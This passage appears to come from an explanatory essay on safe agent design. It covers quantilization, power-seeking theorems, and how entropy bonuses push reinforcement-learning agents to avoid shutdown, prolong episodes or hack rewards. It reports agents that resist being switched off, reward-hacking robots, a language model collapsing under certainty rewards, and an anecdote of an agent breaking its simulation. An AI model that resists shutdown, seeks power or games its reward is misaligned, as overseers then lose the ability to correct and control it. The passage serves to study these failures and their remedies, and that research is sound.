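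*The murderous shortcut* also considers training an agent to dislike unsafe actions, and constructs a toy game in which longer tasks make the agent more likely to gain power in a way its designers do not want. An example with invented numbers illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points for each step of a task, a harmful shortcut halves the number of steps, and the agent's dislike of the shortcut counts as a loss of 10 points. On a 100-step task, the shortcut saves 5 points, so a softmax agent with β = 1 takes it 0.7% of the time. On a 400-step task, it saves 20 points, and the agent takes it more than 99.9% of the time.

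Selection can also make the base distribution worse. A discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that hires at random from teachers whose measured performance passes a threshold. This works if only a limited amount of that performance is fake. If every teacher games the measure as far as possible, a random choice among the high scorers offers little protection.

### Do random choices tend towards power?

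Dangerous plans may be common partly because power is useful for many goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this claim that covers agents that randomize. They use "seeking power" to mean, roughly, moving to states from which an agent can reach many other outcomes.

One example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit is worth the most in four of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives in four cases and dies in two. A softmax agent with β = 1 favours survival in four cases and death in two. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two cases and survives half the time in the other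 four. A quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 2/3 does the same.

The general theorem requires the larger set of outcomes to contain n copies of the smaller one, meaning that one can swap the outcomes in the smaller set with those in each copy without changing the overall list of options. Among all the ways to reassign any utility function's values to different outcomes, at least n times as many then make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including maximizers, minimizers, softmax agents, best-of-k sampling from a uniform distribution, satisficers that draw evenly from everything above a threshold, and quantilizers with a uniform base.

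More randomness can strengthen the tendency to seek power. In the Pac-Man example, a softmax agent with β = 0.05 favours survival in all six cases, because it chooses almost evenly among three outcomes and two of them involve surviving. This applies to random choices among outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is different from turning a steering wheel at random. An agent that only adds noise to its movements may never reach most of the outcomes that power would open up. They also argue that an algorithm must be competent to show these tendencies. An early deep-learning agent could not find its way out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for things in other rooms could make it leave.

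The theorem is weaker evidence of danger than its title may suggest. It counts utility functions without estimating how likely training is to produce each one. Keeping options open can also be harmless, and in Pac-Man it only means staying alive. Most importantly for quantilizers, the proof requires a uniform base. If people rarely seize resources, a base made from their behaviour gives such plans little probability, which removes the symmetry the counting depends on. The symmetry also disappears when a planner selects by a separate safety score, because its choices no longer depend on expected utility alone.

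Philosophers have also questioned how much such theorems show. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to them and applies these to two models, one of which is the earlier work that Turner and Tadepalli generalize. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains at least some truth but might be of limited use for prediction. The theorem therefore gives designers good reason not to draw uniformly from everything a capable agent could bring about, but it does not show that a draw from trustworthy human behaviour would be dangerous.

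### Keeping danger out of the draw

A designer can filter the plans before the agent draws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are dangerous and a filter catches 99 of them, leaving 901 plans. A maximizer will always take the remaining dangerous plan if it has the highest score, while a uniform draw takes it only one time in 901. Random choice is thus a useful backup to an imperfect filter. But over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of taking the dangerous plan at least once is still 67%. The filter also has to identify each dangerous plan, so it misses kinds of harm that its designer never considered.

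To restrict an agent to a list of permitted actions, the designer has to know that everything on the list is safe, including in combination, but need not recognize every dangerous action. An agent that can read files but not change them cannot delete any, even if deleting them would raise its score. This protection works as well for a maximizer as for an agent that randomizes. It matters especially for softmax policies, which give every listed action some probability. *When to use quantilization* notes that if an agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, there is no limit on its possible loss. The designer cannot learn anything about such an action from the base distribution's average harm.

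Another way to compensate for what the score leaves out is to design the task so that many plans are safe. To get one paperclip, for example, a designer could cap the score at one paperclip and give the agent access to steel and simple machinery. People can foresee a safe way to make a paperclip from these, and small variations on it are probably safe too. The agent can then draw at random from all the plans that score close to the cap. The designer needs to know of one safe plan rather than all the dangerous ones, but finding a safe plan is difficult when the task is beyond what people know how to do.

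With a trusted base distribution, the designer needs to know only how much harm the base does on average, but even that is hard to measure for rare disasters. For an agent with q = 0.1 to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the base's own rate must be below one in ten million. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent observations without a disaster, and the observers must be able to recognize a disaster when it happens. Harms that appear only years later would be missing from the record.

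The agent must also not make hidden benefits rarer, as Carey's analysis showed, and doing slightly better than people must be enough for the task. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any important task meets all these conditions.

Drawing once per episode requires no knowledge of which plans are dangerous. If an agent faces the same choice a million times, it can draw an action once and repeat it. A one-in-a-million action then has a one-in-a-million chance of ever occurring, compared with 63% if the agent draws afresh each time. The average number of harmful actions is still one, because the agent would repeat a bad draw a million times. Drawing once is therefore better if the first harmful action would be catastrophic, but no better on average if each one adds the same amount of damage. When the choices differ, the agent has to draw a whole plan, and the designer needs to know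 how often plans drawn from the base distribution go wrong. The benefit also lasts only as long as the episode. If a million users each start an episode with a separate draw, the chance that at least one gets a one-in-a-million plan is again 63%.

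## Does an entropy bonus become one more quantity to maximize?

An entropy bonus rewards an agent at every step where it still has a choice, so longer episodes give it more reward. The agent therefore has a reason to seek out situations with many choices and to avoid ending the episode, whether or not this helps with the designer's task. Longer episodes also give it more chances to sample a harmful action.

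### Counting future entropy

In a task with many steps, the best policy under an entropy bonus is a softmax over the actions' long-run values, which include later bonuses. To calculate these values, let V(s) be the largest expected total of reward and bonus from state s to the end. An action a brings its reward now and V(s′) in the next state s′, so its long-run value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′).

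The formula for the best score in a single decision, with Q in place of the reward, gives

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Researchers call V the *soft value*, and it is zero once the task ends. Since V(s′) includes the bonus for every later choice, an action gains value from the entropy it makes possible.

Suppose an agent has no reward to collect, four actions in every state and ten steps left. At the last step, every Q is zero, so V = (log 4)/β. One step earlier, every Q is (log 4)/β, so V is twice that. With ten steps left,

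V = 10 × (log 4)/β ≈ 13.9/β.

If someone switches the agent off, V is 0, so the agent would give up as much as 13.9/β in reward to keep running, even though it has nothing to do.

An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible futures, and the natural logarithm of that count is about 13.9. An agent that is off has only one possible future, so the logarithm is 0.

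Adding a fifth action that switches the agent off for good gives 1,398,101 possible sequences, and the policy that maximizes entropy over time makes them all equally likely. Under this policy, the agent switches itself off at the first step about once in 1.4 million episodes and is still running after ten steps 75% of the time. By contrast, an agent that chose evenly among the five actions at every step would switch itself off at the first step one time in five and last all ten steps only 11% of the time.

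A designer could reward the agent for switching off. Suppose the reward is 5 points, β = 1, and the agent chooses once, before the ten steps begin, whether to switch off or continue. The agent always switches off without the entropy bonus, but with the bonus, continuing is worth 13.9 points and the agent switches off about one time in 7,000.

The designer can at least calculate how large the reward has to be. With n actions, the bonus never exceeds (log n)/β per step, whereas an error in the proxy may have no known limit. But the limit on the total bonus grows with the length of the task, and with four actions and 1,000 steps left it is 1,386/β. If the agent discounts each later step by a further 1%, the total stays below 139/β however long the task is.

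### Agents that avoid finishing

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, observed this effect in soft actor-critic. In their simplest task, an agent starts at one end of a chain of five nodes and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the other end, which ends the episode. With the entropy weight set to 0.2, an untrained agent, whose entropy is about 0.69 nats, receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step. This turns the loss of 0.05 into a gain of about 0.09, and the agent hardly ever learned to finish. When the algorithm could adjust the weight during training, the agent learned to finish, but more slowly than agents whose long-run values excluded the bonus.

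A more realistic task rewards a simulated two-legged robot for walking forward and ends the episode with a penalty of 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving forward, collecting the entropy bonus while most episodes ran to their limit of 1,600 steps. It was still doing this at two million steps, when the algorithm had reduced the bonus's weight until the bonus was very small. The bonus had created a new form of reward hacking in a task whose original reward favoured walking.

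With continuous actions, the bonus can also give the agent a reason to finish too early, because entropy can be negative. An even draw from a range of width w has an entropy of log w, which is negative if w is below 1. The chain task used a range of width 2. If an engineer rescaled the same actions to a range of width 0.2, an even draw would have an entropy of −1.61, and the bonus would become a penalty for every step. Whether an agent prolongs or shortens its task can thus depend on the units used for its actions.

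### A trap with no early ending

An agent can also go wrong when every path has the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other loses 20. In the bad state, any action loses 1. An agent that can control its second action precisely should choose the good state.

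With a weight of 1 on entropy, the soft values favour the bad state:

| State | Reward under the best policy | Entropy under the best policy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | log 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | log 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues discount the second step by 1%, which makes the values −0.60 and −0.30. The good state gives 2 more reward, but the agent has to keep its action within a tenth of the range, which lowers its entropy by log 10 = 2.30. The entropy the agent gains in the bad state is useless as a hedge, because every action there leads to the same loss.

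By the softmax formula, the agent should take the wrong turn 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, ending in the bad state in almost every run. Its bell-shaped distribution of actions has only one centre, and training put that centre in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, a standard training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

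The trap disappears if the weight on entropy is below about 0.87, since 2/2.30 = 0.87. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that traps can be added to any problem with continuous actions, whatever the weight. They place a new state in front of each possible next state. In the new state, one range of actions leads to the original state and the rest lead to a dead end. Suppose β = 1 and the agent can go to a state worth 5 or a state worth 0. If only a range of width 0.001 leads to the state worth 5, and the dead end has a very low value, the new state in front of it has a soft value of 5 + log 0.001 = −1.9. If a range of width 1 leads to the state worth 0, the new state in front of that one has a soft value of 0. An agent without the bonus can still aim for the narrow range and collect 5, but the path to the state worth 0 now has the higher soft value.

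One can give the agent any policy in the original state by choosing the widths and the dead ends' rewards, without changing what an ordinary maximizer should do. If one does this in every state, the policy that is best under the bonus can earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem shows that such traps are possible but not how often they occur.

Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in real control problems. One task was to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. Soft actor-critic learned well when the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, while PPO succeeded with the same dynamics and starting conditions. Soft actor-critic also did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks. In one of these,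 PPO got stuck behind a wall, while soft actor-critic's more varied behaviour helped it find a way round.

The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a second network on soft actor-critic's own data to estimate values without entropy. At one point in the quadrotor's flight, the values with entropy favoured too little thrust to keep the aircraft in the air, while those without entropy favoured an action that would have returned it to its path. When they made the algorithm use the second set of values wherever the two differed greatly, this mostly corrected its mistakes in the quadrotor and vehicle tasks. This is good evidence that the entropy term caused much of the failure.

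### Maximizing path entropy on purpose

Some researchers study the same incentive as a possible explanation of intelligent behaviour. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) define the *causal path entropy* of a physical state as the entropy of the paths the system could follow from that state over a fixed period. They simulate a force that pushes systems towards states with higher path entropy, without giving them a goal. The force drove a particle to the middle of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In another simulation, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a tube to free a third disc. In a fourth, two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach.

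Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objects that the force should be zero in the simpler examples. The path entropy is the sum of the entropy of the random noise at each time step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, this sum is the same for every starting state, so it does not increase in any direction. Bouncing off the walls does not change this. Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the two puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

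Kappen's point also implies a limit on the effect of an entropy bonus. If every state offers the same number of actions and nothing can end the task, the future bonus can be equally large everywhere, and then it does not affect which state the agent goes to. When Yu and colleagues changed the chain task so that it no longer ended at the last node, soft actor-critic learned the task as well as the other methods.

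The incentive is clear in the *maximum occupancy principle*, because its agents have limited energy and can die. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the goal of behaviour is to maximize the entropy of future actions and, optionally, of the environment's responses. The agents have no other reward, and the value of a state follows the soft recursion. A dead agent has only one action, to stay where it is, so death has value 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that the theory "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

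In one simulation, an agent wandered through four rooms while it had plenty of energy, but headed almost straight for food when it ran low. In another, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle and then took the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive went clockwise 90% of the time. In a third simulation, a four-legged robot was trained by soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero, and the episode ended if it fell over or jumped too high. The robot learned to keep its balance, walk, jump and spin.

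Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to agents that cannot see everything relevant. Their agent lived on a small grid with two food sources and had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. It moved back and forth between the sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs about the food. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual picture, because rewarding states become a means of staying alive to explore.

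These researchers want to explain how animals behave, so they count self-preservation as a success, but for a designer who added the bonus only as a hedge, it would be an unwanted goal. Wissner-Gross drew a similar conclusion in an interview with the news site io9, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, suggesting that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". He also described an early simulated agent on a pogo stick that found a way to break its simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern. This is only an anecdote, and none of the published experiments above included an off switch that the agent could disable. The robot trained without reward is stronger evidence, because it was trained with a standard algorithm and had only the entropy bonus to learn from.

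### The same number as a warning sign

The aspiration-based planner uses nearly the same recursion for the opposite purpose. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* defines the *disordering potential* of a state as the largest path entropy that the agent could cause from there. If P(s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, the equations are

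D(s) = log Σ exp(D(s, a)),

D(s, a) = the average of D(s′) − log P(s′).

Disordering potential is the soft value at β = 1, with the environment's unpredictability in place of the reward. An agent with ten steps left and four actions with predictable effects has a disordering potential of 13.9, and an agent that is switched off has a potential of 0. If each action also set off a fair coin toss that affected the next state, the first agent's potential would be 10 × (log 4 + log 2) = 20.8.

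The paper treats a high potential as dangerous because an agent in such a state could make the world very unpredictable, by malfunction or on purpose. A planner that penalizes the potential therefore has a reason to accept being switched off, whereas an entropy bonus gives an agent a reason to resist.

However, unpredictability differs from harm. A coin toss is unpredictable but usually harmless. A fire that burns everything down does great harm, and afterwards very little is left that could still vary. An agent that strictly minimized the potential might close off as many futures as it could, including those that other people want to keep open. In an experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open almost all the time when the pet's movements counted as much as the agent's own choices, and about half the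 time when only the agent's choices counted. A planner that penalized both kinds of entropy would have a reason to keep the fence closed. The paper on aspirations therefore uses the potential only in a softmin, as it does with its other safety criteria.

### Changing how the agent counts entropy

One remedy is to replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform base policy. In a state with n actions, this subtracts (log n)/β from the bonus, so choosing evenly among four actions gives a bonus of zero. If there is no reward to collect, the agent is then indifferent between running for ten steps and being off. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that the agent no longer gains from just having more actions available.

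The penalty does not remove the trap in the two-step problem, though. Both states there have the same range of actions, so the change subtracts log 2 from both soft values and leaves their order unchanged. Counting entropy only for the current step does reverse the order. The agent still draws from a softmax in each state, but its estimates of what will happen later include only reward. At β = 1, without discounting, the values are:

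| How the agent counts entropy | Ten more steps without reward (off = 0) | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at every step | 13.9 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| KL penalty, uniform base, at every step | 0 | −1.30 | −1.00 |
| Bonus for the current step only | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

If the bonus covers only the current step, an agent choosing between the two states by softmax picks the good one 88% of the time. Given four ordinary actions and an off switch, with no reward for any of them, it would choose each of the five with equal probability, so it would neither seek nor avoid being switched off.

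A KL penalty can avoid the trap if its base distribution already favors the right actions. Suppose the base gives the narrow range of actions in the good state a probability p. The soft value there is then about 1 + log p, which exceeds the bad state's −1 once p is above 13.5%. A uniform base gives that range 10%, which is too low. If the base comes from people who hit the range half the time, the good state's soft value is 0.31, because the penalty for precision is much smaller where people are already precise.

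Yu and colleagues tested the current-step version on a wide range of robot and control tasks, where it generally did as well as ordinary soft actor-critic or better. Some tasks also limited safety violations to about one every 2,000 steps. In the two tasks that involved pushing an object, ordinary soft actor-critic had trouble staying within the limit, while the current-step version stayed within it by the end of training.

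The current-step version also kept the practical robustness of the full bonus. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in which an unexpected L-shaped obstacle blocks the agent's way, the average return was 9.68 for the current-step version and 9.46 for ordinary soft actor-critic. But the proof of an exact guarantee against altered rewards applies to an agent that counts the penalty at every step, so it doesn't cover the current-step version.

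They also tried keeping the bonus at every step but subtracting its running average. This fixed the chain task, but it did clearly worse than the current-step version on tasks where a robot arm had to slide a puck or pick up a box. It also would not fix the two-step problem, because it subtracts the same amount from both states.

### Entropy as a requirement

A designer could instead require a minimum amount of entropy and give no reward for exceeding it. If the requirement covers total entropy over an episode, the agent can meet it by prolonging the episode or by acting randomly where nothing is at stake. Paruchuri and colleagues' method for patrols instead maximizes entropy subject to a minimum reward, so it would also give an agent that can end its task a reason to prolong it.

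Soft actor-critic often has a target for entropy, and raises the weight on the entropy bonus when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. But the bonus still counts towards the values of later states, and the robot that did the splits was trained this way. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic adjustment helped in some of their difficult control tasks, but soft actor-critic still did no better than PPO.

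A separate minimum for every state removes the incentive to prolong the task, because extra steps earn nothing. But it can also force an agent to be random where randomness is dangerous. Suppose the two-step problem requires an entropy of at least 0 nats, the entropy of an even draw from half the range of actions. In the good state, the best policy that meets the requirement hits the narrow range only 58% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, so it averages about −7.9. The agent would do better to choose the bad state and lose 1. To prevent this, the designer would have to know which states require precision and exempt them.

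### Does entropy belong to the policy or to the world?

Heitzig's team opposes agents that maximize any function of the state or history of the world, but does not rule out some kinds of constrained entropy maximization. Their reason is that entropy is a function of the agent's probabilities, not of the world. This is correct for a single decision with a fixed list of actions, because the agent can raise its entropy only by changing its own probabilities.

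The argument fails over many steps. The total bonus is the sum of the policy's entropy in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state, which depends partly on the world. Suppose an agent always chooses evenly among four actions. If someone switches it off after one step, its total entropy is 1.39 nats. If it runs for ten steps, the total is 13.9 nats, even though the policy is the same. An agent that maximizes the total can therefore gain by changing the world, for example by disabling the off switch. When it chooses an action, V(s′) is a score for the state that the action leads to, which is the kind of objective the team wants to avoid. The argument still holds if the bonus counts only the current step's entropy and the agent cannot change its list of actions.

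Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that training can exploit a reward computed entirely from a model's own probabilities. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems without telling it which answers were correct. One of their rewards was the negative of the average entropy of the model's choice of each token. This is an entropy bonus with the sign reversed, so it rewards the model for being certain.

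Accuracy on a coding test rose to 16.6% after 30 training steps, ahead of the 15.4% that training on correct answers reached at step 100. It then levelled off or declined. The researchers tried four rewards for certainty in all, and each led to a collapse:

| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Reward for correct answers, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
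| Entropy measured on the chosen tokens | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Share of repeated text | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The model had learned to write short, repetitive answers that it was very certain about. The rewards were averaged over tokens, so an answer did not score higher merely for being short. But the model predicts each token partly from what it has already written, so it could raise its score by writing text that was easy to continue. An entropy bonus would instead push the model towards text with many possible continuations, and the experiment did not test whether that leads to a similar collapse.
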